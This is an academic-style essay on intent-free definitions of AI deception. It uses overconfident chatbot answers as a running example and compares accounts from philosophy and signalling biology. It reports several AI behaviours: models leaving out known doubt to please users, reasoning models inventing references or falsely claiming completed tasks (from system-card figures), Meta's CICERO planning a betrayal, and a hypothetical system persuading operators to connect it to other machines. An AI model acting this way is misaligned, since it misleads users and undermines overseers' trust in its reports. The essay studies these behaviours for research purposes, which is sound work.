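# Intent-free definitions of AI deception and overconfident answers

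## Overconfident answers, honest errors and deception

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is overconfident when it states answers more firmly than its accuracy warrants. Models usually answer factual questions in plain declarative sentences, which tend to read the same whether the model gets such questions right nearly always or only most of the time. Readers who take these answers at face value will sometimes form false beliefs. Whether this is deception depends on the definition. Philosophers have traditionally required the deceiver to intend the false belief, but several definitions that researchers have proposed for AI systems drop that requirement.

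### Four quantities

Much confusion about overconfidence comes from mixing up four quantities. *Accuracy* is the share of questions of a given kind that the model answers correctly. *Internal confidence* is a measure of the model's own estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. *Worded confidence* is the certainty a reader takes from the phrasing, including from the lack of a hedge such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". The user's *credence* is how likely the user ends up thinking the statement is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

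Worded confidence and a reader's credence are closely related but can differ. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines worded confidence as the probability a reader would assign to a statement based on the reply alone. A pharmacist who reads an unhedged answer about a drug dose has other information too, so their credence may be much lower than the wording suggests.

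The same researchers score how faithfully a reply reflects the model's internal confidence. For each assertion they take the distance between worded and internal confidence, average the distances, and subtract the result from 1:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |worded confidence − internal confidence|

A score of 1 means the wording matches the internal estimate exactly. Under an ordinary question-answering prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time expressed no uncertainty, even on questions where repeated sampling gave contradictory answers.

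Internal confidence is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can observe it directly. When the question has a fixed set of answers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option. For open questions, they sample several replies, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the replies are spread across the groups. They treat both measures as proxies and warn that such probabilities often don't match how likely the answer is to be right.

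The proxies also disagree. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three of them to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small model from the DeepSeek family had an average worded confidence of 0.83 across its reasoning steps. Estimates of its internal confidence were 0.91 from token probabilities, 0.76 from its hidden states (the numbers it computes along the way), and 0.73 from repeated sampling. Its accuracy was 0.63. Its wording was slightly underconfident by the token measure and overconfident by the other two. Some of this disagreement may come from the scales, since the token measure has to be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. Still, any claim that a model "knew" it was unsure depends on which measure is used.

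### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it holds at 70%, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the answers it holds:

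ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

A value of 0 is perfect. Researchers can compute it for internal confidence, worded confidence or users' credence, and the three results can differ.

Good internal calibration does not protect the reader if the model's answers don't express its uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every reply reads "The answer is X", so users who trust the replies will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning. DeVilling compares this to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis but tells the patient "You definitely have X". The doctor's estimates may be well calibrated across many patients, but that doesn't help a patient who never hears them.

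Even a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as when it puts 60% confidence on every answer and gets 60% of them right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the missing ability discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and typical discrimination. To bring its errors down to 5% by not answering when unsure, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Asking a model not to answer whenever it might be wrong can therefore lose many correct answers. If the model expresses its doubt instead, the user keeps the answer and learns how far to rely on it.

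### One model in three versions

To compare the definitions on a single example, suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions without hedging and gets 750 right. Users assume each answer is 95% likely to be correct, so they expect 50 errors, but there are 250.

The 95% is an assumption, though *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) documents that people do over-trust answers of this kind. The gap of 20 percentage points, a calibration error of 0.20, is not unusually large. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10, the average calibration error of those ratings was 0.19 for base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and 0.29 for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

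The versions differ only in what happens before the words reach the user.

| | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Worded confidence | User's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 75% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Version B | 75% | about 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Version C | 75% | about 75%, with the doubt written out in its reasoning | 95% | 95% |

In version A, the model's internal confidence is as inflated as its wording. Its replies are therefore perfectly faithful by the formula of Yona and colleagues (2024), with a score of 1, and the problem is the estimate itself. In version B, the internal estimate is about right but the wording does not reflect it, so the faithfulness score is 0.80. Version C has the same numbers as B, but the model notes its doubt in its written reasoning and then leaves it out of the answer to please the user.

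If version B had told its users that "about three in four" of its answers were right, they would have expected 250 errors and found 250. It would have given just as many wrong answers, and users still would not have known which ones were wrong. The flat wording leads users to expect 200 fewer errors than they get and to hold the 750 correct answers more firmly than they should. Users therefore end up with two kinds of false belief, a wrong answer on 250 questions and a wrong idea of the model's reliability on all 1,000.

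Real models show traits of all three versions. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from a small open model and used the level of agreement among them as a measure of its internal confidence. That confidence was generally too high, as in version A, although it rose and fell with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found a split like the one in version B. Across 30 models, the correlation between self-reported and internal confidence on individual questions averaged only 0.135. The self-reports were numerical ratings given on request, so they are only indirect evidence of how models phrase ordinary answers.

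Evidence for version C comes from developers who can read their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on an early reasoning model, describes an automated monitor that searched about 100,000 responses for false information the model gave knowingly and for crucial omissions. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them. In 0.04% of all responses, the model had made something up, usually a reference, and its reasoning contained signs that it was doing so. The monitor found no case where the model had any purpose other than satisfying the user's request, the motive stipulated for version C.

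In its later system card for GPT-5, OpenAI defined deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, and noted that models may learn to be overconfident even when their reasoning indicates uncertainty. OpenAI's monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 4.8% from the earlier model o3. These figures cover several kinds of misreporting, including false claims about completed tasks, and about one flag in five was mistaken. Answers that hide the model's doubt must therefore make up a smaller share of responses, but the card gives no separate figure.

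### Lying, deceiving, misleading and honest error

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes "lie", "deceive" and "mislead", which everyday speech uses loosely. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and the lie need not deceive anyone. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be untrue. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man is.

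On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If nobody ends up with a false belief, there was only an attempt to deceive. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. A person can deceive by packing a bag so that others think they are going on holiday, by saying something true that suggests something false, or by keeping quiet.

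Many philosophers use "mislead" more broadly than "deceive", to cover causing a false belief with or without intending to. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. Under a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false, Steffi deceives Paul, and a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives anyone who believes it is red. Some philosophers accept that people can deceive by mistake, but many others would say that Steffi only misled Paul.

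Steffi's case is also an honest error, which here means a false statement by a speaker who believes it and conveys no more certainty than they have. Yona and colleagues similarly use "honest mistakes" for wrong answers in which a model is genuinely confident, and they think only better knowledge can prevent them. The 250 errors of version A are honest errors, however much they mislead, but those of versions B and C are not, because their wording conveys 95% certainty when the model's own estimate is 75%.

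B and C are not necessarily lying. A speaker who thinks an answer is 75% likely to be correct does not believe it is false, so stating it without qualification is not a lie under the traditional definition. Any deception in version C concerns the other false belief, the one about reliability. A person who noticed a doubt, left it out to please the listener and let the listener think there was none could deceive by that omission alone. Whether the traditional definition covers a language model that does the same depends on whether the model can be said to have beliefs and intentions, or something close enough to them.

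The traditional definition of deception handles one middle case badly. Michael has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He did not believe that her belief would be false, but many people would say he deceived her. A modified definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers him because it requires only that the deceiver intentionally cause the false belief and not believe it to be true. An AI system that produces assurances without tracking whether they are warranted looks more like Michael than like a liar. DeVilling takes roughly this view, calling the pattern structural indifference to truth and explicitly not deception. The same essay, though, describes the flat 70% answers as deceptive communication. These descriptions are consistent only if "deceptive" there refers to the effect on the reader.

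### Effect, function and state of mind

Deception can be defined by its effect, its function or the speaker's state of mind. The first kind of definition depends on whether a system systematically leaves people with false beliefs. The second depends on whether the misleading behaviour benefits the sender or persists because it misleads. The third depends on what the speaker believed and what they intended the listener to believe.

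A thought experiment in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how a program's outputs can look deceptive when the process producing them is not. The program tosses two coins, one to decide whether it trades shares on insider information and the other to decide whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of the runs it trades and does not admit it, and anyone who looked only at those runs would see a cover-up. But the second toss does not depend on the first, and nothing in the program selects silence because silence misleads. Weighting the coins to make this combination more common would mislead more users, but by the same mechanism. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for cases with an intent to mislead, though he allows that the objective behind it may come from outside the system.

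In the running example, a definition based on effect cannot separate the three versions, since users of A, B and C hold the same 1,000 credences and meet the same 250 errors. A definition based on state of mind separates them most sharply, but it relies on the internal measurements that Gani and colleagues found to disagree. A definition based on function depends on why the model answers flatly, which the example has so far left open. If training rewarded flat answers because they made raters surer than they should have been, then misleading people is part of the explanation for the wording in all three versions, even the sincere version A. If the model merely copied the tone of the encyclopedias and textbooks it learned from, misleading people is not part of the explanation.

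## Defining deception by its effect on beliefs

Versions A, B and C differ only in the model's internals, which users can't see. In all three, users expect 50 errors and get 250. Researchers who define deception by its effect think the definition should depend on what happens to the user, even if it then covers sincere overconfidence as well as concealed doubt. They disagree about whether the false beliefs must also serve some further end, and whether habitual overconfidence counts as deception depends on the answer.

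### Reasons to leave intent out

To show that a chatbot deceived someone in the traditional sense, an investigator would have to establish what the chatbot believed and what it meant the user to believe. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, expects the dispute to continue for some time. Even if they agreed that models have beliefs, the investigator would still have to work out what a particular model believed when it wrote a particular sentence. The intentions of the people involved don't always help either. When a model invents a slander about a real person, no human meant to deceive anyone. A political campaign can send voters model-written messages without knowing that some are false.

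Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue that research on AI deception needn't wait for philosophers to agree on whether AI systems have beliefs. They review the main positions in an appendix to their survey *AI Deception*, later published in the journal *Patterns*. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, so a system whose behaviour is complex in the right way has beliefs and can deceive much as people do. Representationalists also require inner representations with special features, and it is an open question whether models have them. Other writers describe a chatbot as playing roles, which can include deceptive ones. The most sceptical hold that a model only predicts the next word and understands nothing. Park and colleagues reply that some of those predictions still leave listeners with true beliefs and others with false ones, and that observers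 can tell the two kinds of prediction apart.

Tarsney argues that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He concedes that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't, so its inner states could help predict what it will do next. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak Against It*, add a reason to care about false beliefs for their own sake. People want to avoid them, so if well-being consists partly in getting what one wants, a false belief is itself a harm as well as a possible cause of others. On that view, a user who believes a wrong answer is harmed even if they never act on it.

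Tarsney also wants stricter standards for AI than for people, and most of his examples of what people tolerate involve overstated confidence. A lawyer says "I am confident that you will find my client innocent", and a teacher tells a struggling pupil that they can certainly master the material, though neither need be confident. This does little damage because listeners expect it and adjust for it, and because people are too similar in ability to take much advantage of each other this way. He thinks both protections are weaker with AI, which can produce huge quantities of persuasive text and may become very good at it. People may also trust AI without checking, as he trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past a particular billboard. He quotes further reasons from *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues: AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards more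 consistently than people do, a machine's right to lie matters less than a person's, and monitoring machines could be much cheaper.

Judith Simon, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg, argues in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that if deception requires intent, a company can escape blame for a misleading product because nobody can prove intent. She compares this with discrimination, where a practice can count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, whatever its designers intended. She accepts that dropping intent blurs the line between deceiving someone and making a mistake, but thinks the gain in accountability is worth it. This is a moral reason for choosing a definition, and it would do little to persuade someone who wanted to know what deception is.

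### Deceiving by mistake

Ordinary usage gives some support for deception without intent. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) describes telling his son that the son's keys were on his desk. Mele believed this, but he was wrong. Using a dictionary sense of "deceive", he concludes that he deceived his son without intending to and without disbelieving what he said. He also points to sentences such as "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" just means "mistaken".

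"Deceived" can mean "mistaken", and people can cause false beliefs without meaning to, but the conclusion that Mele deceived his son also requires that deceiving someone be the same as causing them a false belief. People also come to believe false things by misjudging a distance or adding up a bill wrongly, and nobody would call those deceptions. Deceiving someone by accident sounds odd in a way that misleading someone by accident doesn't. Mele acknowledges that "deceive" has stronger and weaker senses, and he needed only the weak one, because he wanted to show that people can deceive themselves without planning to. The weak sense is too weak for classifying AI behaviour, since it puts a wrong guess about some keys in the same class as a swindle.

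Mele makes a more useful point in *Self-deception* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), using the example of a father who misreads an encyclopedia article and passes the error on to his child. He writes that people are often rightly held responsible for deceiving others unintentionally when they should have taken more care to get the facts straight or to express them clearly. Version A lacks accurate information about its own reliability, while Version B has roughly accurate information but doesn't express it.

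Unlike the dictionary sense of deception, most effect-based definitions for AI require a systematic pattern, so one mistaken remark about keys would not qualify. A father who was wrong about the keys a quarter of the time and always sounded certain would be a closer match for version A, and his family would have a fair complaint against him.

### False beliefs in pursuit of another outcome

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". The system need not literally have goals. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to leave people with false beliefs and can be explained by what the system's training optimised.

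The main example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta tried to make it honest, partly by training it on a selection of truthful messages. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. CICERO planned the betrayal before making the promise, so the betrayal was not a later change of plan. An observer can call this deception without deciding whether CICERO wanted anything, because training to win explains why CICERO kept making such promises.

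The clause about an outcome other than truth is meant to exclude accidents. Park and colleagues set aside *confabulations*, the plausible inventions that users often take for fact, because these do not in themselves involve an AI systematically manipulating anyone. But their list of outcomes other than truth includes imitating text, along with winning games and pleasing users. They count it as deception when a model repeats a common misconception from its training text, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. A model may invent a reference for much the same reason, because the result resembles its training text. If imitation is an outcome other than truth, the clause can't explain why the misconception counts as deception and the invention doesn't. The remaining difference is regularity, since the misconception recurs in the same form while inventions vary.

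Version C is deceptive on this definition, because the model leaves out its doubt to please the user. The verdict on A and B depends on their training history. If developers rewarded answers that pleased raters, and this produced the flat wording, then an outcome other than truth explains the pattern and both versions deceive, even though A's internal estimate matches its wording. If the flat wording comes from copying encyclopedias, the verdict depends on whether imitation counts as an outcome other than truth, and Park and colleagues give reasons on both sides. Their definition also sets no error rate at which mistakes count as systematic, so two people who accept it could disagree about a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

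### Dropping the clause

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that they follow Park and colleagues, but their definition omits the clause. They define deception as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". Confabulation, which they call hallucination, now counts as deception. It is their standard example of *behavioural deception*, in which misleading output is a side effect of training and nothing indicates that the model selected it to advance an objective.

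Shi and colleagues place *strategic deception* at the other end of the continuum. This label requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason. In their example, a model tells a user that a food supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have had no information about the supplement and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had mixed evidence and agreed with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in every case, so they call it deceptive first and leave its origin for later investigation.

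All three versions of the running example have a place in their classification. Version A fits "False confidence", which their table lists as behavioural deception about the model's own uncertainty. Version B fits their description of omission, where a model fails to flag uncertainty that it could in principle represent (only 18% of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for omission). Version C is close to their entry for strategic omission, "Concealed doubt to appear reliable", but belongs there only if its reasoning shows that the model expected to mislead. A note that the user will trust the answer more if the doubt is left out would meet this standard for strategic deception. A note that the user would prefer a short answer would not, because it shows only a wish to please.

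The words "or maintain" widen the definition further, because a model could then deceive a user by not correcting a false belief the user already holds. To apply this part, someone has to decide what the model should have said, and Shi and colleagues give this as a reason omission is hard to test.

Critics of such broad definitions, including Thormann (2026) in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, worry about losing the distinction between error and deceit. Broad definitions also have a practical drawback. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses the argument that the more phenomena a definition covers, the safer the design it leads to. He answers that if too much counts as manipulation, people lose their sense of what manipulation is, and designers face more requirements than they can sensibly meet. The same could happen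 with deception. A developer told that every hallucination is deceptive learns little about which ones to worry about, unless the definition also has subtypes that distinguish them.

In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) argues that a system has the capacity to deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. The account is therefore not purely effect-based, and a model without goals would not qualify even if it badly misled people. Systems that meet the condition differ in degree along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. A system's position on these dimensions is its deception profile. Version C has the strongest case for meeting the goal condition, provided that pleasing the user is the model's own goal and not just what its developers rewarded.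 The descriptions of A and B give no goal that users' false beliefs would serve.

### What an informed user would believe

Tarsney's definition of deception does not depend on the speaker's goals or on judging a belief to be false. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In these conditions, the person has seen all the available information relevant to the question and had enough time to think about it. Suppose a user gives a claim a credence of 0.6 and would give it 0.7 after full study. A statement that lowers the credence is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 0.95, because 0.95 is further from 0.7 than 0.6 is.

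Tarsney sets the standard by the user's own informed judgement to avoid paternalism. A system built to give people whatever beliefs are objectively justified might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep their view of vaccines in general accurate, and he doesn't want developers to be free to do that. A drawback of this standard is that informed people can still reason badly. If someone would hold on to a mistaken belief even after reading all the relevant information, a true statement that makes them doubt it counts as deceptive.

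For simple factual questions, informed users would look up the answer and be nearly certain of it. Suppose users start with a credence of 0.5 in the model's claim. Flat wording raises that credence to 0.95, which moves users towards the truth on the 750 correct answers and equally far away from it on the 250 wrong ones. Each wrong answer is therefore deceptive with respect to its own question in versions A, B and C. A wrong answer with an honest hedge is also deceptive, because it raises users' credence from 0.5 to 0.75.

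The result is different if we instead measure users' beliefs about how often the model is right. Informed users would check the 1,000 answers and settle on 75%, while flat wording leaves users at 95%. Someone who had expected the model to be right 80% of the time ends up further from the truth. Someone who had expected 50% ends up slightly closer, off by 20 percentage points instead of 25. By this measure, the same 1,000 sentences mislead users whose earlier estimate was above 55% and improve the estimates of those who started below it.

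| | Version A: inflated estimate | Version B: doubt not expressed | Version C: doubt left out to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Deception if training for an outcome other than truth explains the pattern | Same as A | Deception |
| Shi and colleagues | Behavioural deception | Behavioural deception by omission | Strategic deception if the reasoning shows an aim to mislead, otherwise behavioural |
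| Dung | Not deception unless the false beliefs serve a goal of the model's own | Same as A | Deception if pleasing the user is the model's own goal |
| Tarsney | Deceptive on the 250 wrong answers, and on reliability for users who expected more than 55% | Same as A | Same as A |

Tarsney's test is the only one of the four that gives all three versions the same verdict. To run it, evaluators would have to record people's beliefs before they read a model's answers, again afterwards, and a third time after extended study, for many people and many questions. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model and calls it unrealistic at scale. He suggests training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and supply the missing context.

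### The choice of baseline

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so an effect-based definition of deception needs a baseline. Counting the false beliefs a system produces leaves the baseline unstated, because it doesn't compare users' beliefs with what they would have believed without the system.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of people's credences, makes the comparison precise. For each answer, take the user's credence that it is correct, subtract 1 if it is correct or 0 if it isn't, and square the result. The average over all answers is the score, and lower is better. When users give every answer the same credence, the formula reduces to

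Brier score = (credence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

With 75% accuracy, the second term is always 0.1875, so wording can change only the first. The table gives the results for a model that gives flat answers, one that tells users that about three in four of its answers are right, and one that stays silent and leaves users at 0.5.

| | Each of the 750 correct answers | Each of the 250 wrong answers | Average |
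|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answers, credence 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2275 |
| Honest hedge, credence 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Silence, credence 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Flat answers leave people with more accurate beliefs than silence does, but less accurate beliefs than honest hedging does. The comparison with silence matters to someone deciding whether the model should exist at all, and the comparison with hedging matters to someone deciding how it should phrase its answers. Compared with the hedge, flat wording helps a little on each correct answer and hurts a lot on each wrong one. A model that could tell its better answers from its worse ones would do better than the uniform hedge. If it gave half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 60%, and was right at those rates, it would still get 750 right but improve its score to 0.165.

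The advantage of flat answers over silence depends on their accuracy and on the measure of distance. If users give them a credence of 0.95, the advantage disappears once accuracy falls below 72.5%. Tarsney suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If informed users would be certain of the truth, this reduces to the negative logarithm of the credence that a user gives to the truth, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. By this measure flat answers score about 0.79, silence 0.69 and the honest hedge 0.56, so flat answers are worse than silence. They would beat silence again if users gave them a credence between 0.5 and about 0.92, or if accuracy rose above roughly 78%.

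A credence of 0.5 for users who get no answer suits yes-or-no questions, but it isn't always right. If asked what year a bridge opened, most people would give any particular year a very low credence, so even an overconfident answer that is right three times in four would be a large improvement. But users who don't get an answer may look it up. If they used a reference work that is right 95% of the time and gave its answers a credence of 0.95, they would score 0.0475, far better than with anything the model offers.

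Ryder's (2026) definition in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* also avoids mental states, and it has a baseline built in. It covers misleading outputs that a system selects when alternatives that preserve transparency are available and users depend on the system for knowledge. The baseline is therefore an honest hedge rather than silence. Versions B and C could have hedged, since their internal estimates were about right. Version A had no doubt to express, but its developers could have tested it, found the 75%, and told users or trained the model to tell them. Whether A had an alternative therefore depends on whether "available" covers what the developers could have done.

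### Beliefs about the answer and beliefs about reliability

On the 750 correct answers, users' beliefs about the answer are true, but their beliefs about the model's reliability are false. A user who learns the right year for a bridge's opening still trusts the model at 95% when 75% is warranted. A definition that covered only wrong answers would exclude these cases. Shi and colleagues list claims about the world separately from reports of the model's own uncertainty, so a correct answer can still count as false confidence.

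An honest hedge corrects users' beliefs about the model's reliability on all 1,000 questions, but it leaves them leaning towards the wrong answer on 250. Only better knowledge would correct those answers. A mistaken belief about reliability also lasts longer than a mistaken belief about one answer, because a user who looks up and corrects a wrong answer may still trust the next one too much.

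## Defining deception by what keeps the misleading behaviour going

Under a functional definition, misleading behaviour is deceptive only if it persists partly because it misleads people. The sender needn't intend anything, but accidents and honest mistakes don't qualify. The idea comes from biology, where researchers needed a way to describe deception by insects, snakes and flowers.

### Signals that pay because they mislead

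Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and when a *Photinus* female on the ground flashes back, the male comes down to mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, answer with the same pattern and eat the males that land. A firefly surely has no view about what another firefly believes, but biologists treat this as a standard case of deception.

Not every false signal is deceptive. A capuchin monkey that gives a predator alarm when there is no predator may be distracting higher-ranking monkeys from food, or it may have made a mistake. The monkeys that hear it are equally wrong either way. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) say they think any account of deception must distinguish it from mistakes, a requirement they call the Error Condition.

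The standard account meets it by looking at who gains. In the version developed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and if signals of its type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q by how much the signal changes the probability of q:

information = log₂ (probability of q given m ÷ probability of q)

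A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that actually holds or raises the probability of one that doesn't. Suppose that before any flash there is an 80% chance of no female at a given spot, a 15% chance of a *Photinus* female and a 5% chance of a *Photuris* female. If both kinds of female always answer, a flash changes those chances to 0%, 75% and 25%. When the flash comes from a *Photuris*, it makes the presence of a *Photinus* female five times more probable even though none is there. That is about 2.3 bits of misinformation, and the *Photuris* benefits by eating the male she attracts.

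A test of whether a signal makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate overall would not count the firefly's flash as deceptive, as Birch (2019) shows in *Altruistic Deception*. The flash correctly rules out an empty spot and, in the example, raises the probability of the true state from 5% to 25%, so the male's beliefs become more accurate just before he dies. Flat answers also score better than silence on the Brier score, so the same test could fail to count an overconfident model as deceptive.

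Even a wrong answer with an honest hedge carries misinformation in Skyrms's sense, so the standard account distinguishes deception from error mainly by whether the sender benefits. Many biologists have dropped the requirement that the receiver be worse off, and Artiga and Paternotte would also drop the requirement that the sender benefit. They cite an experiment in which some people told lies that left them slightly worse off but helped someone else a lot. These lies were deceptive even though they did not benefit the liars.

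### What a flat answer means

The standard account assumes that a signal has a meaning that can be false. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a problem with this assumption. If someone says "dog" while pointing to a dog 80% of the time and to a tree 20% of the time, a child could conclude that "dog" means a dog and that the speaker sometimes lies. But in signalling models where a signal's meaning is determined by when people send it, "dog" seems to mean "80% likely to be a dog". By the same reasoning, if an AI model's unhedged answers are right 75% of the time, they mean "75% likely", so the model cannot be habitually overconfident.

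One reply is that users learned what unhedged sentences mean from other speakers. Gregory McWhirter, whose account Artiga and Paternotte discuss, replaces misinformation with misuse in the definition of deception. A sender misuses a signal by sending it under different conditions from the average sender. If unhedged sentences elsewhere are right 95% of the time, a model whose unhedged sentences are right 75% of the time misuses them. But the average accuracy would fall as models wrote more of the text that people read, so the misuse would shrink without any model improving.

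Artiga and Paternotte object that a comparison with the average leaves out history. If a mutation suddenly made part of a population misuse a signal, they would call this a collective error, because the misuse had not spread through its effect on receivers. A model that picks up unhedged sentences from its training text, and is wrong more often than the people who wrote them, is in a similar position.

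### Exploiting a useful habit

Birch's definition avoids the question of what signals mean. He calls a signal, sent in a particular situation, deceptive if four conditions hold:

- The signal brings about some behaviour in the receiver.
- The receiver behaves this way because doing so benefits receivers in a different situation, which the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint.
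- The signal belongs to a strategy, a pattern that can pass from one generation to the next, and is not a one-off.
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers behaving this way in the actual situation.

The firefly case meets all four conditions. Males descend because descending to a *Photinus* female has led to offspring, and the predator's strategy survives because males also descend to her.

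Birch does not require the payoffs to go to the sender. Adult pied babblers make a purring call when they bring food, and their young learn to come to it. After a predator alarm, the adults make the same call without any food, which draws the young birds away from the danger. Birch counts this as deception even though it may save the young birds' lives.

Unhedged answers can meet the conditions about the receiver. Suppose people accept unhedged statements without checking because speakers who sound sure have mostly been right. Unhedged wording then triggers a habit that serves them well with reliable speakers but badly with a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. If the model consistently answers this way, the behaviour is also more than a one-off. Whether it is deceptive then depends on the last condition, which Birch included to exclude by-products. That condition holds if the wording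 survived training because people accepted wrong answers, but not if it survived only because it resembled encyclopedias.

On Artiga and Paternotte's own definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state and does cause one. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Monkeys' alarm calls exist because real predators set them off often enough, so a mistaken call misinforms without having that function. In humans, an intention can supply the function. So if version C's written reasoning counts as an intention to make users too sure, the omission has a misleading function whatever happened in training.

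Birch thinks this definition can count honest senders as deceptive when they have too few signals. A signal that has to serve for two situations raises the probability of both, including the one that doesn't hold. Suppose an application accepts only an answer from a model, with no room for a hedge. That answer may be the most helpful thing the model can send, but on a loose reading of "misinformative" it would be deceptive. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* makes a related objection to functional theories, and to Skyrms's in particular, which is that they class some perfectly cooperative uses of a limited channel as deceptive.

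In reply, *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) narrows the definition. A deceptive trait must have the function of causing a representation with false content, and it must do this by partly copying something else. A stick insect copies a branch, and a liar's sentence copies one that an honest speaker would say. The resemblance between monarch and viceroy butterflies isn't deceptive, because both taste unpleasant, and a bird that can't tell them apart is missing part of the truth but doesn't believe anything false.

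The comparison with copying suits language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. A poorly supported but unhedged answer looks like a sentence from a well-informed author, and readers may treat it as one. But models copy honest and dishonest sentences in the same way, so the answer is deceptive only if the copying also has the function of producing false beliefs. Artiga and Paternotte suggest in a note that raising the probability of a false representation might be enough, since a false forecast may only make people surer of something they already believed. Overconfident answers often have this effect on users who already leaned towards a wrong answer.

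### Krstić's four conditions

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, applies the functional idea to people as well as animals. The western hog-nosed snake deters predators by playing dead. For any behaviour, result and context, Krstić's analysis has four conditions, given here with the snake as the example:

1. The behaviour has a certain result in that context. Playing dead deters predators when they are near.
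2. It produces the result by misleading. Predators leave because they take the snake to be dead.
3. Its function in that context is to mislead.
4. Partly because it has that function, it contributes to misleading someone.

The conditions about function and actual misleading are sufficient for deception. Krstić includes the conditions about the result because they explain why the behaviour exists. Suppose a swindler tells someone that an uncle in Nigeria has left them a fortune and asks for ten dollars to transfer it. The result is getting the money, and the function is to produce the false belief. If the victim sees through the story but pays out of pity, the swindler gets the result without deceiving anyone. If the victim believes the story but has no money, the swindler deceives them without getting the result.

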